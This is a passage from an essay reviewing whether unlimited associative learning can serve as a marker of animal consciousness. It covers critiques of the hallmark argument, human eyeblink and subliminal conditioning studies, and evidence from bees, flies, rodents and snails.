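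This still falls short of broadcast, because signals from several systems can meet at one point and produce a decision without the result going back to any of them. Birch and colleagues doubt that such a one-way system could have evolved, and they may be right, but they offer no model or simulation to support the doubt. The gap matters because a global workspace theorist would regard global broadcast as the decisive hallmark.

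The primer's argument for intentionality is that an animal must represent stimuli in some way to store links between them. But a sea slug that withdraws more strongly after training has also stored something about a stimulus, and Ginsburg and Jablonka do not think that sea slugs have unlimited associative learning. The hallmark is meant to include representations of the world and the body, which storing a link does not require. Jablonka and Ginsburg make a better case in 2025, arguing that the learning involves goal-directed behaviour in a strict sense, in which an animal represents both what its action will produce and that outcome as a goal. The devaluation test, which was designed to detect this, gives evidence that a rat represents the food but not that it represents its own body.

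The argument for agency is that an animal has to select actions to learn how they are linked, and needs a body to act. This is true, but any animal that can move meets the requirement. The primer's table of hallmarks connects agency with top-down cognitive control over movement, which is much more demanding, and Birch and colleagues do not explain why associative learning would need it. Later descriptions are no less demanding. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* lists "goal-directed voluntary behavior", and the 2025 paper refers to voluntary actions under flexible control.

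Self–other registration has a clearer rationale. An animal that mistook the effects of its own movements for events in the world would learn false associations, so it needs some way to tell the two apart. But sea slugs and nematodes already do this with copies of their motor commands. In their popular account, Ginsburg and Jablonka call the hallmark "a sense of self" and say that an animal needs a stable point of view to compare stimuli. They do not show that a simple copy of the motor command would be inadequate.

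### Irvine's objections

Irvine doubts that unlimited associative learning is related to the hallmarks as premise 2 requires, though she does not dispute that the hallmarks are jointly sufficient. Ginsburg and Jablonka had criticized other researchers for redescribing a condition for consciousness and treating the result as a marker. For example, someone who believes that consciousness requires global broadcast may simply devise a test for global broadcast, but the test will not help anyone who disagrees that consciousness requires it. Irvine's first objection is that unlimited associative learning is partly a redescription of the same kind. Learning about compounds tests for binding, learning about stimuli from several senses tests for broadcast, trace conditioning tests for integration over time, and reward learning tests for an evaluative system.

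This objection threatens the claim that a single marker achieves more than a list of separate tests, but it doesn't make premise 2 false. If a feature of the learning is just a hallmark under another name, the learning certainly requires that hallmark. The comparison with life suggests a reply. Unlimited heredity also overlaps with items on Gánti's list, namely information storage and reproduction, but it is informative because it seems to require other capacities, such as a metabolism, that are not part of its definition. Unlimited associative learning would be informative in the same way if it required hallmarks that its definition leaves out. A defender can add that if the five features form a natural cluster, evidence of some of them is evidence of the others, which would not be true of unrelated tests. But the evidence for the cluster is still limited, and the first reply makes the argument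 depend on the hallmarks that the definition does not contain.

Irvine's second objection is that unlimited associative learning is a poor guide to intentionality, agency, embodiment and self–other registration, which she treats as one ability. An animal with this ability represents itself from its own viewpoint as a body acting in space, pursues goals and selects its actions from the top down. Merker, and separately Barron and Klein, have argued that this ability is sufficient for consciousness. Irvine accepts that some learning, such as learning one's way around, plausibly depends on it. But she argues that associative learning is not a direct test of whether an animal can choose actions from moment to moment while its body moves and its sensory input keeps changing. She would test for that with experiments on decision-making and studies of how the nervous system controls action, which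 would give two markers instead of the one Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed.

An experiment that Birch and colleagues cite in the primer illustrates her concern. Harnessed honey bees learned to discriminate between patterns that combined cues from two senses. This is good evidence of compound learning, but a harnessed bee has little opportunity to show how it controls its body in flight.

In *Learning and the biology of consciousness* (2021), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reaches a similar view by a different argument. He agrees that the hallmarks were important in the evolution of consciousness but thinks that unlimited associative learning may have had a smaller role. An active animal has to respond to events as they happen and distinguish the many sensory changes caused by its own fast movements from changes in the world, whether or not it learns anything. Birch and colleagues reply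 that abilities that evolved at least partly for learning can also serve other purposes.

The best answer to Irvine's second objection is that premise 2 is only a claim about what unlimited associative learning requires. The learning could be a poor measure of agency and still be impossible without it, just as finishing a marathon requires a working heart, although a doctor would choose a different test to examine one. Birch and colleagues argue that the learning requires an animal to distinguish stimuli that it causes from stimuli that it does not, and that this comes close to having a point of view. They reject a stronger condition that other commentators proposed, a three-dimensional representation of the space around the animal, because an animal that knew the world mainly by smell and touch might be conscious without one.

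This answer preserves a modest version of premise 2, that a learner that moves must allow for its own movements. The claim that it must also have a model of its whole body, or control its actions from the top down, remains unsupported, and these were the abilities that made Irvine's package look sufficient for consciousness.

### How basic is basic enough

In the primer, Birch and colleagues write that unlimited associative learning needs "some basic form" of seven of the hallmarks, and "some form" of integration over time. This qualification makes premise 2 easier to defend, but the argument is valid only if each hallmark means the same thing in both premises. If premise 1 is about fuller forms of the hallmarks, the two premises don't show that an animal capable of this learning is conscious.

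A hypothetical animal with only the minimum that each stated reason requires shows how this could undermine the argument. All of its features would be unremarkable in a small nervous system. Some of its neurons respond to combinations of features, and a trace lingers after each stimulus. A reward signal varies with hunger. Informative stimuli have more effect than others, and signals from two senses come together at one point. The animal keeps a record of which outcome followed which stimulus or movement, chooses between turning left and turning right, and cancels out the change in what it sees when it turns.

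If these abilities count as the eight hallmarks, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 implies that this animal is conscious, which is not generally agreed. If they do not count, premise 1 is still appealing, but Birch and colleagues have not shown that unlimited associative learning requires more than these abilities. The argument works only if each hallmark is simple enough for the learning to require it and the eight together are rich enough to produce experience. Some level of complexity may meet both conditions, but the premises do not identify it.

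Masciari and Carruthers (2021), in *Perceptual awareness or phenomenal consciousness?*, pose a related dilemma. If the project traces a minimal perceptual awareness that psychologists can fully describe from the outside, they call it "worthy but dull", because people want to know which animals have experiences. If it claims to answer that question, it assumes what it should prove. They grant that all the listed properties accompany consciousness in people. But people have them in a fully developed form, and researchers do not agree how far each could be "pared down" before the set stopped being sufficient for consciousness.

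Birch and colleagues answer by starting with a conscious person and removing abilities that experience does not seem to require, including language, inner speech, rational planning, mental imagery and the ability to think about other minds. They argue that some version of the minimal architecture for unlimited associative learning remains, and that it is still sufficient for consciousness. They have evidence for some of these steps. People who have recovered from aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, report that they were conscious during it, and people with aphantasia have experiences although they cannot form mental images. Birch and colleagues admit that the evidence is weaker that experience does not require the ability to think about other minds.

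However, this subtraction cannot settle the question, because language and mental imagery are not among the eight hallmarks. Someone with aphasia still has a human brain's capacity for binding, attention and global broadcast, so the case shows that consciousness does not require language, but not how simple the broadcast could become. Each case also removes only one ability. A person who has lost language may still have imagery, and a person without imagery can usually speak, so neither case resembles an animal that has never had either ability.

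The minimal architecture offers a more promising reply because it could fix what "basic" means. Each hallmark would then be whatever the central association unit and its two-way connections provide, just as the chemoton gives minimal metabolism a definite meaning. Birch and colleagues introduced the architecture partly because some critics saw the list as a collection of unrelated items. If both premises referred to this architecture, "basic" would mean the same thing in each. But premise 1 would then be the claim that any living organism with such an architecture is conscious. This is a specific hypothesis about mechanisms, and the agreement that made the original list attractive does not automatically extend to it. *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* similarly argues that, without commitments about mechanism, the framework provides no way to distinguish a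 genuine cluster of properties from a "clutter" or to decide important borderline cases.

A defender might also say that basic hallmarks produce basic experience. Birch and colleagues suspect that the transition to consciousness was gradual, more like a dimmer switch than a light switch. Simpler forms of binding, attention and evaluation would then produce fainter or poorer experience, and there would be no exact level for the premises to identify. But a dimmer switch can also be off, and the comparison does not show that an animal with only the simplest forms of these hallmarks has any experience.

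Evidence from people could support the marker without relying on the hallmarks. If people could never learn in this open-ended way about stimuli they did not consciously perceive, that would link the learning directly to experience, at least in human brains. Extending the inference to bees would still need a separate argument, because their nervous systems are far smaller. But if people could do all of this learning without awareness, that would be strong evidence against the marker, however the hallmarks were defined.

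## Whether people can learn this way without awareness

In their primer, Birch and colleagues expect people's conscious experience of a stimulus and unlimited associative learning about it to "come and go together". If someone never consciously perceives a stimulus, this kind of learning about it should fail, although simpler learning may survive. For example, a person might manage delay conditioning but not trace conditioning with an unperceived tone, and first-order conditioning with an unseen picture but not second-order conditioning with unseen compounds. They might learn to tell apart simple unseen stimuli but not novel unseen compounds. An unseen stimulus might gain value from a reward, but the person could not quickly revise that value when the reward changed.

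The prediction depends on the claim that unlimited associative learning requires mechanisms that are enough for experience. A person should experience a stimulus and be able to learn about it if its signals reach those mechanisms, and should do neither if they don't. The experiments have to begin with people because only people can report what they experienced.

### How to remove awareness

Some methods keep people with normal sight from noticing a stimulus. Backward masking hides an image, while other methods leave the stimulus in view and occupy the person's attention. In the attentional blink, someone who has just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images misses a second that follows soon after. In inattentional blindness, someone absorbed in a demanding task fails to notice something otherwise obvious. The experimenter then compares what people learn about stimuli they report with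 what they learn about stimuli they miss.

This comparison can mislead because a masked image is brief and the brain may process an unattended one less fully. If people learn nothing from such an image, the signal may have been too weak. Testing people with blindsight avoids part of this problem. They have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in one region of the visual field, but can still respond to some of what appears there. An experimenter can show them the same picture for several seconds in the blind region and then in the intact one. Birch and colleagues predict unlimited associative learning only in the intact region. They mention similar conditions in hearing and smell, for which the evidence is weaker.

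Researchers could also look for patterns of brain activity that accompany conscious perception and check whether the same patterns accompany this kind of learning. Two candidates are the P3 wave, an electrical response to a stimulus, and global ignition, a very fast spread of activity across the whole cortex. Birch and colleagues don't choose between them, but predict that whatever the true signature of conscious perception turns out to be, it will also be a signature that a stimulus is available for unlimited associative learning. Until researchers agree on a signature, no result can count clearly against this version of the prediction.

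### The eyeblink experiments

The main evidence in favour comes from a 1998 experiment by the memory researchers Robert Clark and Larry Squire. Participants heard two sounds, a tone and white noise, only one of which predicted a puff of air to the eye. People who had learned the difference would blink more often after that sound than after the other. Clark and Squire used both delay and trace conditioning. In the trace version, a gap of between half a second and a second separated the sound from the puff. Afterwards, participants answered a questionnaire about how the sounds and the puffs were related.

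People learned the delay version whether or not they had worked out the relation, but only those who had worked it out learned to blink at the right sound in the trace version. Clark and Squire also tested patients with amnesia, who learned the delay version but not the trace version. None of these patients could describe the relation. Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* reports tiny samples, with three to seven healthy volunteers per group and four patients. The patients are also an imperfect test of awareness because they had damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas, which learning across a gap might require for reasons unrelated to awareness.

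Clark and Squire (1999), in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, tried to prevent awareness instead of only measuring it. Nine people did a distracting task during trace conditioning, and another nine did one during delay conditioning. The task prevented trace learning but not delay learning. This is better evidence than the 1998 comparison, in which people who noticed the relation might also have been more attentive or better at learning in general.

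In *Parallel Acquisition of Awareness and Trace Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Manns, Clark and Squire (2000) tracked people's knowledge from trial to trial. They asked 14 people to predict the puff of air and 12 to predict their own blinks. Predicting the air made people more likely to notice the relation between the sounds and the air and helped them learn to blink at the right sound, while predicting blinks hindered both. Awareness and conditioning developed at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show whether awareness produced the learning, the learning produced awareness, or something else produced both.

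Attention could be that third factor. Gottlieb, following Paula Droege and colleagues, suggests that the second task drew attention away from the sounds, and that trying to predict a blink drew it away from the connection between sound and air. Attention may also occur without experience, since there is evidence that people with blindsight can attend to the region where they report seeing nothing. If trace conditioning requires attention, these experiments could have had the same results even if experience made no difference.

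In 2001 the same group ran a simpler version with only one sound and 20 people in each condition. Clark reports a correlation between awareness and conditioned blinking of 0.49 in the trace group and −0.13 in the delay group. With only 20 people, the true correlation in the trace group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.77. The difference between the two groups' correlations falls just short of statistical significance by the standard test.

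Another of the group's experiments did not depend on sorting people into aware and unaware. The air followed the tone on only half the trials, in irregular runs. After several tones without air, people tend to think that air is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. But under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each tone without air should weaken the association. Expectation and associative strength therefore predict opposite patterns of blinking. Blinking followed expectation in the trace group and associative strength in the delay group. This is good evidence that the two procedures can involve different kinds of learning, and that conscious expectation matters more in the trace procedure.

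### Hearing the tone and knowing what it means

Participants could hear the sounds in all of these experiments, but the unaware ones did not know that the tone predicted the air. Psychologists call this knowledge contingency awareness, and *In the Blink of an Eye*, a paper on fear and startle responses, defines awareness in the conditioning debate this way. The primer's prediction is instead about whether the person consciously perceived the stimulus at all.

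If a person hears the tone but doesn't notice what it predicts and fails to learn, that is evidence that conscious perception is not enough for trace conditioning. The prediction, however, is that conscious perception is necessary. A defender could argue that nobody can notice what a tone predicts without hearing it, so if trace conditioning requires noticing the relation, it also requires hearing the tone.

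That argument is reasonable for people but hard to apply to bees. Clark and Squire measured awareness as knowledge that a person can put into words, and they link it to the memory system that people use to recall facts and events. A bee may have nothing like it. If bees learn across a gap without such knowledge, they do it differently from people, and the human results provide little evidence about whether learning in bees involves experience.

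### The dispute over delay conditioning

Clark and Squire's contrast also depends on delay conditioning occurring without awareness, which other laboratories have often failed to find. Knuttinen and colleagues (2001) ran a large series of experiments on younger and older adults, using several time intervals, and found that awareness was associated with learning in both procedures. In 2011, Peter Lovibond's group tried to reproduce the original delay result with a shorter questionnaire, and only aware participants learned. Weidemann and Antees (2012), in *Parallel acquisition of awareness and differential delay eyeblink conditioning*, used a task that made awareness develop more slowly. Again, only people who could predict the air puff learned to blink selectively.

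Lovibond and colleagues reported the most thorough of these tests in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013). They told 166 students that the experiment was about hearing. On each trial the students heard letters spoken at different volumes, followed by a tone, and had to say which letter matched the tone's volume. Fifty of the tones came with a puff of air. To further disguise the link between tone and puff, the experimenters added 25 puffs with no tone before them and 25 blank trials. The delay group had 82 students, and the trace group, which had a one-second gap between tone and puff, had 84.

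Participants who had noticed the relation learned more, and the difference was about as large in the delay group as in the trace group. Participants also pressed a button whenever they expected air, which let the experimenters estimate when 79 of them became aware. Before that point, these participants blinked and pressed the button only slightly more on trials with a tone than on trials without one. Afterwards the difference in blinking was much larger. Lovibond and colleagues conclude that a single system may produce both conscious knowledge and conditioned behaviour.

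Some evidence still favours Clark and Squire. Papka and colleagues, in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning and Awareness Revisited* (1997), tested 140 adults who were busy with other tasks and found no relation between reported awareness and conditioning. Bolaram, Coe and colleagues, in *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020), gave 60 students the delay version with pairs of sounds that varied in similarity. With a tone and white noise, aware and unaware students both learned. With tones of 1,000 and 1,400 hertz, aware students learned sooner, but unaware students caught up. With tones of 1,000 and 1,150 hertz, nobody learned, although 15 of the 20 students knew which tone predicted the air. The second result went against Bolaram and colleagues' prediction that awareness would be necessary when the tones were similar. However, each condition had only 20 students, and only nine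 in the second were unaware.

Voluntary blinking may explain part of the disagreement. A participant who knows that a puff of air is coming can close her eyes on purpose, and an experimenter may count this as a conditioned response. Awareness would then seem to improve conditioning even if it only added deliberate blinks. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* describes the role of such blinks as unresolved. Its title reports that voluntary and conditioned blinks match in timing, so timing alone may not distinguish them.

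If Lovibond is right about delay conditioning, the primer's prediction still holds, because Birch and colleagues say only that simple learning may occur without awareness. But the eyeblink experiments would no longer give special support to unlimited associative learning, because awareness would accompany a simple kind of conditioning just as closely. A researcher could use the same data to argue that limited learning is also a marker of consciousness.

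### Learning from stimuli that people do not report

Experiments with hidden stimuli come closer to what the primer predicts. Birch reviewed several of them in 2019 and concluded that none had convincingly demonstrated unlimited associative learning without awareness. Each showed at most some of the features of this kind of learning.

Candace Raio and colleagues reported in 2012 that people can quickly learn to fear a stimulus they do not consciously see, but that they soon lose this fear. Birch classes the result as subliminal fear conditioning and does not attribute to it any of the features that distinguish unlimited learning.

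In a 2014 experiment by Ottmar Lipp and colleagues, people saw subliminal pictures, including one of a wallaby, and received an electric shock as the picture disappeared. Their skin's electrical response, which rises with fear, came to rise as soon as the picture appeared. Birch counts the wallaby as novel because people have no built-in fear of it, and as compound because it has many visible features. But the shock came straight after the picture, so the experiment did not test trace conditioning, and the learning was first-order. People also may not have learned about the wallaby as a whole. A response to one patch of colour or one outline would produce the same result but would not meet the strict standard of 2016.

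Ryan Scott and colleagues (2018) reported that people learned to associate stimuli from different senses, a spoken name and a picture of a profession, without consciously perceiving either. Birch again sees at most two features of unlimited associative learning here, compound stimuli and novel stimuli. Neither the name nor the picture had any value, so the learning resembles only the first stage of sensory preconditioning.

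Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) reported that people can learn about rewards from subliminal stimuli. The primer allows for this, because animals with limited learning can also associate an action with a reward. The result would count against the prediction only if people adjusted immediately when the reward lost its value, as rats do when they pass the devaluation test.

Trace conditioning without awareness would be a more serious problem, and Gottlieb cites an apparent case. Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) found trace conditioning in sleeping people, using a procedure in which the second stimulus followed on only some trials. Trace conditioning is one of the five features, and Birch and colleagues say it should be impossible with an unperceived stimulus. They could reply that people can have experiences while asleep. People dream, and a sleeper might briefly experience a stimulus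 and forget it by morning. That reply is plausible, but it makes later reports weaker evidence that someone experienced nothing.

The experiments on rats with severed spinal cords do not rely on reports, because the learning took place without the brain. They are the firmest evidence that some learning occurs without experience, at least if experience requires a brain. But they are also the furthest from unlimited learning, because the stimulus was a simple shock that already triggered a reflex and the conditioning was first-order.

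How much these results matter depends on how one reads the prediction. In his 2019 review, Birch asks whether anyone has shown the whole combination without awareness, and by that standard these results do not count against the marker. In the stricter 2020 primer, Birch and colleagues predict that without awareness people will fail at each of trace conditioning, telling novel compounds apart, and rapid revaluation. If Lipp's participants feared the wallaby and not other pictures of similar complexity, they did something that this version predicts people cannot do without awareness. Birch and colleagues could drop the strict version and predict only that people cannot show the whole combination without awareness, but that prediction would be harder to refute.

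To test the combination directly, an experimenter would first pair a visible stimulus with a shock until people feared it. She would then show a masked compound followed by the visible stimulus, with no shock, and check whether people came to fear the compound. For comparison, she would also show a second masked compound made of the same features but never followed by the feared stimulus. Adding a short gap after the first compound would also test trace conditioning. In 2019 Birch knew of no experiment that had demonstrated second-order conditioning of any kind with subliminal stimuli, and of none that had looked for it and failed to find it, so he called the link between this learning and consciousness untested.

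### Deciding who was unaware

Even if an experiment of this kind succeeded, researchers would argue about whether the participants were really unaware. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, a commentary on the 1998 eyeblink study, raised the difficulty of assessing subjective awareness, and psychologists still disagree about how to do so.

A small change in the cut-off for awareness can alter the result. Lovibond and colleagues scored participants on five questions and at first classified anyone with three or fewer correct answers as unaware. These 52 people showed a trace of conditioning that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). When they moved the 15 people with exactly three correct answers into the aware group, the remaining 37 showed no reliable conditioning. They infer that the first cut-off had classified some partly aware people as unaware. The smaller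 group also made an effect harder to detect, but they argue that the drop was too large for this to explain it.

Bolaram and colleagues point out problems with both usual measures of awareness. A questionnaire at the end may miss something a participant knew during the experiment and then forgot, and it can't show when she became aware. Asking participants for predictions on every trial avoids these problems but draws their attention to the air, which may change what they notice and learn. It also doesn't distinguish someone who expects air from someone who knows why it is coming.

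In studies of masked pictures and blindsight, people may see something faintly but say they saw nothing. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that blindsight patients may have poor conscious vision and report seeing something only when they are confident. If so, their learning from things shown in the blind region would not be evidence of learning without experience. Experimenters can guard against this by counting learning as unconscious only if people do no better than chance when they guess what was shown. But unconscious perception might also improve guesses, so this rule could exclude the cases the experiment was meant to find.

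These difficulties mostly make the marker harder to refute. Whenever someone reports unlimited learning without awareness, a defender can suspect that the participants were slightly aware. That suspicion is fair if a separate measure of awareness supports it, but if the only evidence of awareness is that the participants learned, the defender has assumed the link that the experiment was meant to test.

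### If consciousness only helps

If researchers find unlimited associative learning without awareness, conscious experience of a stimulus would not be necessary for such learning. Birch's fallback is that conscious experience might still make the learning faster or more reliable, in line with his facilitation hypothesis. Researchers could then study how conscious and unconscious learning of this kind differ.

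Ginsburg and Jablonka claim that any animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious, whereas the fallback supports only the claim that such an animal is more likely to be conscious. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a species is conscious, and conscious species are twice as likely as others to learn in this way. Finding the learning would then raise the probability of consciousness from one half to two thirds. Nobody knows the real ratio. Human experiments cannot measure it directly because they compare seen with unseen stimuli in conscious people, while the ratio compares conscious species with non-conscious ones. The marker would also no longer give a latest possible date for the origin of consciousness, since a lineage might have had the learning long before it had any experience.

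A defender might try to keep the stronger claim by arguing that people who learned from an unseen compound would still be conscious of other things, so they would not be an example of an animal that learns this way with no experience at all. Perhaps only conscious creatures could evolve the capacity, even if it sometimes works on stimuli they do not experience. But the defender would then have to give up the prediction that, for each stimulus, experience and learning occur together or not at all. Almost no human experiment could then count against the marker, because nearly every participant is conscious.

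The evidence might instead favour a simpler marker. Birch suggests that second-order conditioning alone might require consciousness, even with stimuli that are neither novel nor compound. Ginsburg and Jablonka's list would then be longer than necessary. Snails are capable of second-order conditioning, so there would be a reason to think they are conscious that the full list does not provide.

For now, the human results make it risky to infer consciousness from a single feature. If people can learn about novel compounds without awareness, as Lipp's and Scott's experiments suggest, then a bee that learns about them may also do so without experience.

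## Which animals show it, and when consciousness began

Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that unlimited associative learning is found in most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honey bees and fruit flies) and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). If the marker is reliable, all these animals are conscious. This list is slightly more cautious than the one in their 2019 book, which Birch quotes as "all vertebrates, many arthropods and some cephalopod molluscs".

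They think this kind of learning is absent in other invertebrates, including nematodes, annelids (such as earthworms) and gastropods (slugs and snails). They are tentative about this because researchers have studied learning closely in only a few species of molluscs and annelids.

### The evidence, animal by animal

Most of the relevant experiments were not designed to study consciousness or to look for all five features. The table draws mainly on the primer by Birch and colleagues and adds later results on insects. "None cited" means that the primer cites no experiment, not that the animal failed one.

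| Animal | Novel compound stimuli | Second-order conditioning | Trace conditioning | Quickly revisable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in devaluation tests |
| Rabbits, pigeons, goldfish | Yes | Yes | Yes | None cited |
| Honey bees | Yes, with images | Yes, with smells | Probably, with smells | Can reverse a learned choice between smells |
| Fruit flies | Yes, with images | Yes, with smells | Yes, with images | None cited |
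| Octopuses, squid, cuttlefish | None cited | None cited | None cited | None cited |
| Pond snails | No known test by 2020 | Yes, with simple tastes | None cited | None cited |
| Nematodes (*C. elegans*) | No success by 2016 | None cited | None cited | None cited |

For cephalopods, the primer relies on the 2019 book's survey of learning research and on anatomy. Anatomy is a poor substitute for learning experiments.

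The entry for bees under revisable value is also weaker than it looks. Komischke, Giurfa and colleagues (2002) note in *Successive Olfactory Reversal Learning in Honeybees* that bees trained to respond to one smell and ignore another can learn to reverse the choice. But in a reversal the bee experiences the new outcomes directly, so it could relearn a stored value for each smell through trial and error. A rat in the devaluation test has to adjust before it has ever pressed the lever for the spoiled food.

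In *Trace conditioning*, Rivi, Ponkshe and colleagues (2026) propose experiments on the pond snail that vary the gap between the stimuli, the strength of the stimulus and the presence of distractions. Positive results would supply one of the missing pieces of evidence for the snail, but it would still need to pass a test with compound stimuli.

### Second-order conditioning in honey bees

The evidence that bees can learn by second-order conditioning comes from Hussaini, Komischke and colleagues (2007), in *Forward and backward second-order Pavlovian conditioning in honeybees*. Earlier experiments had been inconclusive. The 2007 study used a reflex that Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, describes as one of the two main ways to study learning in bees. The experimenter straps a hungry bee into a holder that leaves its antennae and mouthparts free. When sugar water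 touches its antennae, the bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, to drink. If a smell regularly comes just before the sugar, the bee learns to extend its proboscis at the smell alone.

In the first experiment, bees learned that smell A came with sugar and smell B did not. Then they met a new smell, C, which began just before either A or B and partly overlapped with it. About 40 per cent of the bees extended the proboscis when C preceded A, but only 20 per cent did so when C preceded B. A had apparently acted as a reward. Familiarity alone cannot explain the difference, because all the bees had met C with a familiar smell.

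The second experiment tested whether the order of the smells mattered. Again, 40 per cent of the bees responded when C came before A, compared with 20 per cent when A came first. This suggests that the bees were learning what C predicted, not just that the two smells went together.

In the third experiment, Hussaini and colleagues paired C with A before A had any value, then trained the bees with sugar. This is sensory preconditioning by the usual definition. In the test, 25 per cent of the bees responded to C if it had come before A, and 15 per cent if it had come after.

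These effects are real but modest, since most bees did not respond to the new smell even in the best condition. The experiments also tested only part of what the marker requires. The bees learned about single smells, not combinations whose meaning differed from that of their parts, and the smells overlapped, so the bees did not have to link them across a gap in time.

The findings are separate partly because of the methods available. Harnessed bees learn readily about smells, whereas the classic work on visual patterns used bees that flew freely to a target. Giurfa describes newer virtual-reality arenas in which a tethered bee learns to distinguish objects by colour and shape. Such an arena would give experimenters enough control over timing to test second-order conditioning with images.

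### Trace conditioning in fruit flies

Earlier tests of trace conditioning in flies often used smells, which may linger through the gap between the two stimuli. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* avoided this problem by using colours instead, and found that flies could link a colour to an electric shock that came after the colour had disappeared.

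Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, ran a much fuller set of visual experiments. They glued each fly to a pin inside a small sphere, onto which a projector cast images. The fly could beat its wings but not move forward, and a camera detected its attempts to turn from the difference between its left and right wingbeats. During training the fly saw two images, a bright upright T and a bright inverted T, only one of which was paired with heat. An infrared laser supplied the heat, warming the fly's body from 25 to 35 °C within half a second. In delay conditioning the image and the heat ended together. In trace conditioning the heat came 5 to 40 seconds after the image disappeared.

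After seven rounds of training, both Ts appeared on opposite sides of the fly for 20 seconds, and the fly could now turn the scene by trying to turn itself. Grover's team scored its preference as

PI = (t₁ − t₂) / (t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is the time the fly spent facing the safe T and t₂ the time it spent facing the one that had predicted heat. A fly that faced the safe T for 14 seconds and the other for 6 would score 0.4, and a fly with no preference would score 0. Flies learned to avoid the dangerous T with gaps of up to about 20 seconds. They learned nothing if the experimenters left out the image or the heat, or gave the heat first.

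The next experiments tested whether distraction interfered with this learning. During training, flies received half-second puffs of air that were too gentle to change their flight. The puffs impaired trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. Delay conditioning might have survived only because it was stronger, so Grover and colleagues also made the puffs stronger, longer and more frequent, and separately gave flies less training. Delay conditioning still survived. Flies therefore resemble the people in Clark and Squire's 1999 experiment, who failed at trace but not delay conditioning while doing a distracting task. The similarity suggests that trace conditioning needs attention, or something like it, in both species. It does not show whether the flies experienced the T, because attention is hard to separate from awareness in flies, as it was in people.

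Brain recordings showed how the flies might bridge the gap. A ring of neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure near the centre of the brain, stayed active after the image disappeared. This activity lasted longer as training went on, and distraction shortened it. Silencing these neurons impaired both kinds of conditioning, while silencing neurons in the mushroom bodies, which are best known for their role in learning about smells, had no significant effect on either.

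The experiment comes close to combining trace conditioning with compound stimuli, because an upright T and an inverted T have the same two bars in different arrangements. But a fly could tell them apart by noticing only whether the horizontal bar was high or low. To rule this out, the experimenters would need shapes that a fly couldn't tell apart by any single feature.

### Experiments that combine features

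Since the primer appeared, some experiments on mammals have combined two of the five features. In 2022, Coureaud and colleagues found second-order conditioning in newborn rabbits with a 30-second gap between smells, although lingering odour may have made the actual gap shorter.

Sounds and lights can be timed more precisely. *Parabrachial Calca neurons mediate second-order conditioning* (2024) reports that mice that already feared a light learned to fear a tone that ended half a second before the light came on. Other mice did not learn when the gap was 30 seconds, when the tone and light came together, or when the light came first. So mice can combine the two features, but only across a gap far shorter than the minute or more described in the 2016 paper.

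A 2025 experiment on rats, *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior*, tested how a gap at one stage of learning affects the next. The rats first learned to associate a lever with food, with different intervals between the two, and then heard a sound paired with the lever. Earlier work had found, surprisingly, that although a long gap before food usually weakens an animal's response to a stimulus, that stimulus can then be better at giving value to a new one. According to one recent model, the rat learns to associate food with the faint memory of the lever that remains when the food arrives. In this model, a sound paired with the lever also brings back only a faint memory of it, which closely matches what the rat has learned.

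This is some evidence that trace and second-order conditioning interact in mammals. The work on insects is less direct. In *Functional dissection of a neuronal brain circuit mediating higher-order associative learning*, Rachad, Deimel and colleagues (2025) studied the circuit that lets a stimulus with learned value act as a reinforcer for flies. *How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers* (2025) reports that bees learned about visual patterns they probably could not see while feeding, so some memory of the patterns had to last. None of these experiments tested all five features together.

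### Whether the parts add up to the whole

Birch's main objection to the proposed distribution, in 2019, concerned the abilities that Ginsburg and Jablonka had counted as "proxies" for unlimited associative learning. These included conditioning with compound stimuli, learning from the results of actions, navigation, and learning about numbers and concepts. Birch argued that the first two are only parts of unlimited associative learning and that it is unclear how the others relate to it. According to Giurfa's review, bees can sort images into categories, learn rules such as "same" and "different", and show some understanding of zero. This learning is impressive, but it doesn't show that bees can form chains of associations between compounds.

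The objection matters because people seem able to do some parts of unlimited associative learning without awareness. *Fishnition* extends the point to trace conditioning, citing evidence that it can occur with masked stimuli and in patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no signs of awareness. Birch concluded that it was premature to say even that bees probably have unlimited associative learning.

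A year later, he and his co-authors acknowledged in the primer that nobody had tested the whole package, but they thought it "very plausible" that rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have it. They made the same conjecture about bees and flies, though they admitted that there was no hard evidence. Their reasoning depends on the claim that the five features form a natural cluster, so an animal with several of them probably has the rest.

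This is a good reason to expect that a full test would succeed, but it cannot replace the test. Evidence for the cluster has to come from species in which researchers have looked for the features separately and found them together. Someone who assumes the cluster to fill in a missing result for bees cannot then count bees as evidence for it.

The features must also work together on the same stimuli. Birch and colleagues concede that bees and flies might use distinct mechanisms for images and smells, each of which falls short of unlimited associative learning. The fly results make this a serious possibility, because second-order conditioning with smells depends on the mushroom bodies, while Grover and colleagues found that trace conditioning with images does not. The experiments used different senses, so flies may still be able to combine the two abilities. But a fly with a separate circuit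 for each could pass both tests without being able to learn a chain of images separated by gaps in time. The evidence that the features work together is stronger in mammals, where the same animals have shown second-order conditioning across a gap.

The fly arena could provide a better test. After a fly had learned that an upright T predicted heat, experimenters would show it a new pattern, then a blank screen for a few seconds, then the T, all without heat. If the fly later avoided the new pattern, but not a rearrangement of its parts, it would have shown every feature together except revisable value.

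### Three origins and a Cambrian date

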